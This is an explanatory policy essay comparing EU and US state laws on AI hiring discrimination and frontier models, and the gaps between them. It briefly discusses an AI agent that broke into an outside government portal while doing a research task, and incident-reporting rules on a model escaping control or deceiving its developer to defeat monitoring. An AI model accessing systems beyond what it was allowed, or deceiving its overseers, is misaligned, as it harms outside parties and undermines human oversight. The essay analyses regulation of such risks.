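No single employer could distinguish this gap from chance, and each would pass the four-fifths rule of thumb. Across all of them, 3,000 fewer women would get interviews. The model's developer could test for the preference using matched CVs and realistic prompts, and correcting it once would help candidates at every employer. The high-risk rules would still be necessary for problems that arise at one employer, such as a badly chosen criterion. The drafters were right that the developer can't solve those, but they gave too little weight to bias in the model itself, which affects every employer that uses it.

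### Protection before December 2027

The drafters' reasoning also depended on the high-risk rules being in force. The rules for hiring systems were originally due to apply 12 months after the duties for model developers, but the postponement has extended that gap to 28 months.

In the meantime, candidates depend mainly on discrimination law and the GDPR. The GDPR may require an employer to assess the risks to candidates before processing their data. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to examine their effects on fundamental rights. This could include how a networking site ranks profiles, but not how an employer's agent chooses among them.

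None of these laws specifically requires anyone to test the hiring agent for bias before an employer uses it. They mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong, and the women in the example would have no reason to suspect it. The AI-specific rules already in force require only one company in the chain, the model's developer, to consider discrimination, and the developer may decide that the risk is not systemic.

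### What the AI Office has told signatories

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the AI Office's account of the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained that, as part of monitoring a model after release, developers can analyse how people use it. This information supplements pre-release tests and can inform several stages of the risk assessment.

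Analyzing usage data could partly make up for the missing early tests. A developer might learn that thousands of customers had started to screen job candidates with its model, even though the agents' sellers excluded hiring in their terms. That change might require a new risk assessment. But the AI Office said that monitoring can include usage analysis, and the code lists it only as an example.

The meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses in some developers' safety frameworks, which let a company consider releasing a less safe model if competitors have already begun to do so. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories they could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards.

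This is looser than the code's wording, which allows a developer to proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable and makes no exception for what competitors do. The code does apply the reasoning behind the clauses elsewhere. It exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

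That reasoning works when the danger is access to something already available, but poorly when agents cause harm themselves. If a competitor's agent breaks into websites, a second agent with the same fault will break into more of them. Similarly, a second biased model will reject candidates whom the first never screened.

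## How have US laws on automated decisions fared?

The EU has postponed its rules for hiring systems, but New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Its record shows how a rule written for fairness works on the simple scoring tools its drafters had in mind. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law against algorithmic discrimination in many kinds of decision, then repealed it before it came into force. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as new rules in California.

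### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 requires employers that use a covered tool to publish the results of a yearly bias audit and to notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have emailed their notices. Each employer also judges for itself whether the law applies, because coverage depends on how much weight its recruiters give the tool's output. Two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which the study called "null compliance".

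Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results have good reason not to publish them, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fines. Those run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The number of published audits later rose from a very low level. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

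The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. A software vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

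The city relied on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to its helpline, staff directed three of them correctly. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, and according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that AI has screened them. The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including staff training and more inspections that don't depend on complaints.

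### Would the law cover a written summary?

General-purpose AI explains almost none of this record. An employer can avoid an audit of an ordinary CV scorer by playing down the scorer's role in hiring, and the city can overlook a missing report whatever software the employer uses. The law also puts its duties on employers, although vendors usually hold the data auditors need. The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a covered tool and keeping all the audits in one public register.

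Language models create a separate problem, because they can help a recruiter without producing a score. The law covers "any computational process" derived from machine learning, so a language model is clearly the right kind of technology. Whether its answers count as the "simplified output" that the definition requires is less clear. Suppose a recruiter asks an assistant about one CV and gets one of these answers:

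- "Match: 62 out of 100." This is a score.
- "Six years as a shift supervisor. Recommend an interview." This contains a recommendation.
- "Six years as a shift supervisor, then a two-year gap." This only describes the CV.

The law can cover the score and the recommendation if the recruiter gives them enough weight. It probably doesn't cover the description, which could influence the recruiter just as much. A recruiter who reads 350 summaries instead of the CVs knows only what the model included. If the summaries mention career gaps but not the reasons for them, candidates who took time off to raise children may do worse.

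Adding summaries to the definition would not be enough, because an auditor can't say which summaries are above the median. The auditor could compare the recruiter's selection rates for men and women, but these would depend on the recruiter's judgment as well as the model's summaries. A better test would give the model matched CVs for men and women and check whether its summaries differ. New York's rules don't require this, so an employer may be able to avoid an audit by asking the model for a written summary instead of a score.

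### Colorado's first law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed on 17 May 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in a US state, according to GLACIS (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems that made consequential decisions, or were a substantial factor in them, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in outcomes as well as treatment. The law did not prescribe a calculation such as the impact ratio. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), employers would have needed risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews.

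Supporters of Colorado's AI Act wanted companies to prevent discrimination before it harmed anyone. Technology companies argued that the law would be costly and would drive business out of the state. The state's leaders also had doubts. Governor Jared Polis supported a delay, and in August 2025 legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, StateScoop reported. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, was sceptical, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

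In March 2026 a working group set up by Governor Polis proposed a narrower law based on notice and transparency. Legislators introduced a similar bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes the duty of care and the impact assessments, and focuses on what companies must tell each other and the people they make decisions about.

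| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered tools | AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, with risk management and impact assessments | Documentation from developers; notices, explanations and records from deployers |
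| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation of the tool's role, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, under the state's consumer-protection law | The same, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |
| Defence for companies | Finding and fixing the violation while following a recognised risk framework | No equivalent defence |
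| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

Both laws treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 for each one. The new law gives companies 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. This correction period expires in 2030.

The new law does less to prevent bias, since no one has to test a tool for it before using the tool. But one of its duties suits changing models better than an annual audit does. A developer must tell deployers about any update likely to materially affect the tool's results, and both must keep records for three years. A rejected candidate can ask which version the employer used. If an employer's agent started to advance fewer women after a model change, the employer would therefore know when the change happened, but the law wouldn't require it to compare selection rates before and after.

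The law also leaves existing discrimination law in place. A court can divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer according to their relative fault. The law voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, can't use such a clause to make the employer pay for the vendor's own violations.

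### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

Under the 2024 law, a system's output only had to be capable of changing the outcome, and any content that an employer used as a basis for its decision could count, so the law would have covered a written summary. The 2026 law requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the choice. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise information for human review, but this exclusion should not apply if the summary includes a recommendation or another inference that influences the decision.

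It is hard to prove whether an output affected a recruiter. The attorney general's office proposed two tests in August 2026, and its October revision adopted the one that Byte Back (2026) had judged easier for businesses to satisfy. Under the revision, the output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

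Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter and a tool may both reject an unqualified candidate for good reasons. Crenshaw adds that the presumption reduces the incentive to have people review decisions. Consumer groups want stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other organisations in asking for them.

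Crenshaw is right that when recruiters agree with a tool, that doesn't prove the tool influenced them. But the employer has the records, so it is reasonable to make the employer show that its recruiters reached their own conclusions. Otherwise Colorado would repeat New York's mistake of letting employers decide, without showing evidence, that their tools don't matter.

An employer could also measure the influence directly by hiding the assistant's recommendations from some recruiters. Suppose that, among similar candidates the assistant recommended rejecting, recruiters rejected 90% when they saw the recommendation and 60% when they didn't. The recommendations would then have changed about three in ten of the decisions made by recruiters who saw them.

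### Chatbots and prohibited uses

Both Colorado laws have an exclusion for chatbots, but they define it differently. The 2024 law excluded a chatbot if its usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion did not apply if the chatbot made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so the law would have covered an assistant that ranked job applicants, regardless of its usage policy.

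The 2026 law excludes technology that answers people's questions or generates content for them if it meets two conditions. First, nobody may have marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision. Second, its usage policy must prohibit people from using its output in such decisions. Under the old law, a seller that wanted the exclusion had to prohibit a kind of content rather than a use.

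The exclusion may no longer apply if a recruiter ignores the policy and asks the assistant to rank applicants. Its text refers to what "a person" intends, whereas the law's provisions on liability refer to uses intended "by the developer", which suggests that the recruiter's intention counts too. On that reading, the exclusion ends when the employer starts to use the assistant for hiring, and the employer must give notices, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review.

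The developer would still owe the employer nothing. Its disclosure duties apply only if somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, and it isn't liable for discrimination that results from a use it didn't intend or contract for. A clause that prohibits using the tool for hiring moves responsibility to the employer, as it does under the EU AI Act. Candidates are better protected in Colorado, though, because the employer owes them its main duties without anyone first having to show that it has become a provider.

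The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes an example that applies to agents built on another company's model. In that example, a company that builds an application on other companies' language models and markets it for consequential decisions must obtain whatever documentation the law requires from those developers and pass it on to customers. The seller of a hiring agent would have this duty, but if the model's developer never offered the model for hiring, there may be no documentation to pass on.

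### xAI's lawsuit and the federal government

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's 2024 law. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment, and that Colorado was forcing it to change training data and system prompts to fit the state's views (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order. The order told the department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and criticised Colorado's by name.

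The parties, including the state, agreed to a pause, and a judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's law on 27 April. Under the order, xAI would file a new motion or complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted either rules for the law or a replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies cannot be penalized for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

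Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in October and enforcement remained suspended. The suspension applied to the old law, and whether it will protect companies that violate the new one isn't clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could delay the new law's January start.

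xAI's free-speech argument had most force against the duty of care, since reducing bias in a general-purpose model may change its answers on many subjects. The new law has no such duty. xAI could still object to being made to disclose information, but a notice that an employer used software does not require a developer to change what its model writes. Even so, a federal proposal in July 2026 singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after its repeal, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported.

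The federal government has also withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and the EEOC later told its staff to close complaints that relied only on this theory. Under the same policy, the EEOC plans to withdraw parts of its guidance on the four-fifths rule. Workers can still sue without the agency's help, because Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute.

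### California's two approaches

California has two sets of rules that treat human involvement very differently. The state's privacy rules, which take effect in January 2027, cover automated technology only if a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The privacy rules also exempt most small businesses, whereas Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size.

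Where the privacy rules apply, people get a notice before the system is used and can ask how it processed their data, opt out, or appeal to a human. An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. This exception gives employers a reason to collect evidence that their tools work and are fair.

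California's civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply existing employment-discrimination law to any computational process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one. The rules therefore cover a tool even when a manager makes the final choice. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias.

The differences between New York's law, California's privacy rules and Colorado's new law are easiest to see in particular cases.

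| Use | New York City | California privacy rules | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool scores applicants, and nobody reads the applications below the cut-off | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An assistant summarises CVs without rating anyone, and a recruiter reads both | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| An assistant recommends rejection, and a recruiter reads the CV and agrees | Covered only if the recommendation has enough weight | Not covered | Presumed covered under the October draft |
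| An agent contacts people who haven't applied, then drops some of them | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

### Can an applicant sue the vendor?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether older discrimination law can apply to the company that supplies a tool. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that its screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He sued Workday itself, which argued that it was not his prospective employer.

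In July 2024 a federal court in California rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, since they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had supported the agent theory, and the court wanted to avoid a gap in liability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim in a nationwide action.

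Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken that view, HR Dive reports, so this part of the case could still fail on appeal. In June the court let disability claims proceed on the theory that software may use employment gaps as a proxy for illness or disability (Freeman Mathis & Gary (2026)).

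The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated. But its reasoning about legal agents could apply to newer products, because it depends on what work an employer hands over, not how the software does it. A company selling an AI agent that finds, contacts and rejects candidates does more of the employer's traditional work than one selling a CV scorer. The argument would be weaker against a developer of the underlying model that had no part in the hiring and didn't know about it.

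In a lawsuit, a court can also order both the employer and the vendor to hand over their records. The plaintiffs' experts can then combine the employer's hiring decisions with the vendor's version history, which many auditors cannot do. But a lawsuit takes years and helps only people who know they were rejected.

### Does law aimed at the decision work better?

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's new law as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes. One good argument for this approach is that a rejected candidate loses the same job whether the software produced a score, a paragraph or a shortlist, so a law focused on outcomes doesn't need rewriting for each new product. Illinois has gone further than Colorado in this direction. Since January 2026 it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions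 and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI.

The evidence supports this view for people who have applied for something. Colorado's duties to explain and review a decision work for an assistant as well as for a CV scorer, and so does the reasoning in the Workday case. But Colorado's law regulates how companies explain decisions more than outcomes, since it doesn't require anyone to measure whether one group does worse. Its exclusions for summaries, chatbots and search also bring back distinctions between tools.

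The exclusion for search matters most for the hiring agent that opened 60 of 400 profiles. Colorado protects anyone whose opportunity a company "evaluated", so a person doesn't have to apply first, as they would in New York. The 15 people whom the agent contacted and then dropped have a strong case that the employer owes them an explanation. For the people whose profiles it skipped, the employer could reply that the agent was only searching. The better reading is that choosing whom to consider for a job is part of selecting an employee, but the law doesn't settle this. A law about decisions wouldn't cover an agent that breaks into a database without making a decision about anyone.

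How a law is enforced may matter as much as its wording. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new notice and review duties. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

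## What do US frontier-AI laws regulate instead?

Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination applies when software influences a decision about a person. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power, that apply regardless of how customers use the models. California's legislature passed the first such bill in August 2024, three months after Colorado adopted its law. Because Congress was inactive, Inside Global Tech expected the Colorado law and the California bill to become de facto national standards if California's governor signed the bill.

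### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on critical infrastructure. The bill also counted similar harm that a model caused while acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

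Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it in its own business.

The bill treated a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative", so the hiring agent would have counted as one if it ran on a large enough model. But the bill only required the model's developer to stop derivatives from causing critical harm, so how the agent chose candidates would have been irrelevant.

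Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Fairness-era rules use these same criteria. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

### Three nearly identical laws

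A year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". The law keeps the computing threshold and still applies regardless of how anyone uses the model, so it addresses Newsom's first objection mainly by requiring less of developers. On his second objection, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

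New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws.

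| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Harms | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
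| What developers publish | Safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, with the framework from 2028, plus an audit report |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Discrimination | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
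| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, like the largest in the earlier EU example, would be presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside all three American laws.

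Any company that trains a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases, including its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. The main fines in all three laws apply only to these large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report a serious incident, but the state could not impose those fines if it failed to do so.

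Mass harm counts as catastrophic only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

None of the four texts lists discrimination or bias among the harms. The closest provision in either California text is a plan for a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The published list of intended uses could help show whether a developer offered its model for hiring, which matters under Colorado's law. But the developer doesn't have to say how well or how fairly the model performs that task.

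### Who decides what is safe enough?

Under all three laws, a large developer sets its own limits on risk. The state can fine it for breaking its own framework, but the developer may loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or found a way around them.

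SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care, so courts could have judged them by a standard they hadn't written themselves. In SB 53, California's legislators relied on disclosure instead. Colorado's legislators made a similar move to disclosure in 2026, when they dropped their state's duty of care.

Illinois is stricter than the other two because it requires an independent auditor to check each year that a large developer has met its duties, including following its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework even if the framework is weak. New York considered audits too, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law left them out.

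### Agents used only by their developer

The three laws cover a developer's internal use of its models more clearly than the EU AI Act does. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from this use, and the developer's safety framework must address internal risks, such as a model getting round oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York and Illinois require the state's agreement.

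Incident reporting is much narrower. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

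OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It could have met the fourth test only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Even for incidents that qualify, the deadline starts only when the developer learns of them, as under the EU code of practice.

SB 1047 had a broader test, requiring a report whenever a covered model's autonomous behaviour, "other than at the request of a user", demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. An agent that broke into a government portal while researching medical spending could well have met that test, since the same ability might be used against a hospital or power grid. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

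### Federal proposals in 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier-AI law. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that sought to override state AI laws and a March 2026 White House legislative framework that urged Congress to adopt a uniform national approach. California, New York and Illinois still have their own frontier-AI laws. California and New York would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois would do so only if the federal rules also matched its requirements on risk assessment and audits.

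Officials are also considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers by law. Under the design discussed in Lawfare, companies could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers in this way, as an example of a body whose rules keep pace with its industry. The main objections are that the companies would control the body or that it would stifle them.

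The federal government may already be controlling releases informally. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, neither developers nor anyone else can check those decisions against a published standard.

### The case for regulating uses

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares frontier-AI rules from several countries and American states. It finds that the rules share methods such as risk assessment and transparency but differ in what they govern. Wang and colleagues would usually regulate what people do with AI and the consequences, because of four differences between task-specific and general-purpose AI.

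The uses of a general-purpose model have little in common. One model might write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code, which raise questions about suitable content, client confidentiality and security flaws, respectively. These uses share mostly technical features of the model, such as its size or the computation used to train it. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to cover many uses but address little that is specific to each.

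Testing is also harder, because testing a model on its own leaves out the people and organisations that will use it. Wang and colleagues criticise SB 1047 on this ground, because it would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm, although much would depend on what others later did with it.

General-purpose AI also raises legal problems that task-specific systems rarely did. It can reproduce copyrighted work, invent libellous claims, imitate voices for fraud and possibly help someone make a weapon. Each problem has its own laws, experts and acceptable level of risk, so lawmakers writing a single AI statute may overlook the people who understand each one best.

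The fourth difference is the number of companies involved. American product law generally holds a component's maker liable if the component is defective or the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the final product. This rule works for a car's brake pad, which remains a separate part, but less well for a model that another company has fine-tuned, because a court can't easily separate the original model's behaviour from the changes. Wang and colleagues still think developers should bear some responsibility, because many companies depend on models that a few developers control.

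Rules based on technical features also encourage companies to design around them. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and possibly comparable or greater risks. A computing threshold could similarly miss a misinformation bot built with little computing power while covering a harmless climate model.

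### When a technical threshold is justified

Wang and colleagues do accept technical rules as a last resort, under three conditions:

- a rule about uses or consequences is demonstrably impractical
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs

Their example of the first condition is nuclear safety, where contamination can be so severe and lasting that governments regulate materials and plants directly instead of waiting for an accident. For the second, they suggest requiring image generators to block nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because the harm is well documented, immediate and inexpensive to cause. Facial recognition illustrates the third, since some American cities and states consider it dangerous enough to ban government use.

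The case for regulating models is strongest for disasters such as an engineered pandemic. A fine afterwards would not repair the damage, and the culprit might be one user among millions. A safeguard in the model can work against any malicious user. The computation used to train a model is also easy to measure. Caputo (2025) explains that it has let regulators roughly predict a new model's abilities and focus on the few companies able to build one.

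Caputo also warns that this advantage may not last, because developers now rely less on ever-larger initial training runs. The state laws partly address this by also counting later training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under all three laws. But the laws don't count the computation a finished model uses while working on a task, which can also improve its results. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

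Wang and colleagues propose tracing the whole "risk chain", the steps that lead from an intention to a harm, instead of relying only on rules for models. To make a biological weapon, someone must turn an idea into genetic data and then into a living organism, which takes materials and a laboratory. Screening orders for these materials could stop an attack even if a model had supplied the idea. Regulators should then check whether AI removes any of these obstacles, for instance by finding a recipe that uses uncontrolled ingredients.

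### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier statutes should cover large AI developers themselves, rather than particular models or uses. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.

This approach suits risks that arise from how a company works. Weak network security or careless monitoring can affect all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. A law that applies to the company can require good practice across the company, which can't escape the law by training a model just below a computing threshold. The approach also spares start-ups and ordinary businesses that use AI.

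The three state laws base their duties only partly on the company. They set a revenue threshold, but it applies only if the company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A rich developer with 20 models just below that level would have no duties under these laws. A rule based only on company size would not cover a small firm that downloaded a capable model and ran a dangerous agent.

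### Two agents, three approaches

| Target of the law | The hiring agent | The agent that entered the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Uses and consequences | Covers the employer, whichever model the agent uses | Makes someone answer for the break-in, usually afterwards |
| Models | Covers the model's developer, who doesn't know the job or the candidates | Can require tests and safeguards beforehand, if the model is above the threshold |
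| Companies | Covers a large developer, but not the small firm that sells the agent or the employer | Covers the developer's monitoring, internet access and reporting, whichever model it was running |

Regulating how AI is used is clearly best for the hiring agent. Discrimination law already applies to the employer's decision, so the first of Wang and colleagues' conditions for a technical threshold isn't met. A computing threshold would also produce an odd result. Two employers could reject the same woman for the same bad reason, but only one of their agents would run on a covered model. The developer should still test for bias that affects many employers, but that duty could depend on whether it offers the model for hiring rather than on the model's size.

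The Medicare breach better supports regulating companies. A law against unauthorised access describes the harm well, but computer-crime law usually depends on a person's intent, and OpenAI had only asked for research on medical spending. The failures were largely in OpenAI's practices. It gave an agent access to outside systems without the company's usual safeguards, and took weeks to find the breach in its own records.

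A technical rule could also meet the three conditions here. Agents have already carried out break-ins, a similar one at a hospital could be severe, and limiting an experimental agent's internet access is a small burden compared with that harm. But such a rule should depend on what the agent can do and reach, since training computation is only a rough guide to either.

### Harms that fall between the laws

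The frontier laws cover disasters, and the automated-decision laws cover important decisions about individuals. An agent can do considerable damage without causing either.

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network, copies a million patients' records and causes $40 million of damage. Nobody dies, and the loss is 4% of the billion-dollar threshold. Colorado's law doesn't apply either, because the agent made no decision about any patient. Ordinary laws on data breaches and negligence, which the frontier laws leave in place, might help, but the developer would probably not have to report the incident under any of the three.

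The same problem arises when harm is spread over many small events. If a chat assistant gave two million people wrong advice about benefits and each lost $600, the total would be $1.2 billion. This would not count as a catastrophic risk under the frontier laws, because the losses did not come from a single incident and bad advice is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. Automated-decision laws would not cover it either if the people never applied for the benefits. Likewise, in the earlier example where 3,000 women lost interviews across 1,000 employers, Colorado's law would entitle many of them to a notice and an explanation, but neither it nor the frontier laws would require anyone to add up the lost interviews.

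The gap in incident reporting would be the easiest to close. A state could require any company running an agent to report unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage, and to tell the system's owner. New York might not need a new statute for this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and the amending bill lets that office consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to ask frontier developers about smaller break-ins, but it could not extend the law to a firm that only runs an agent on someone else's model.
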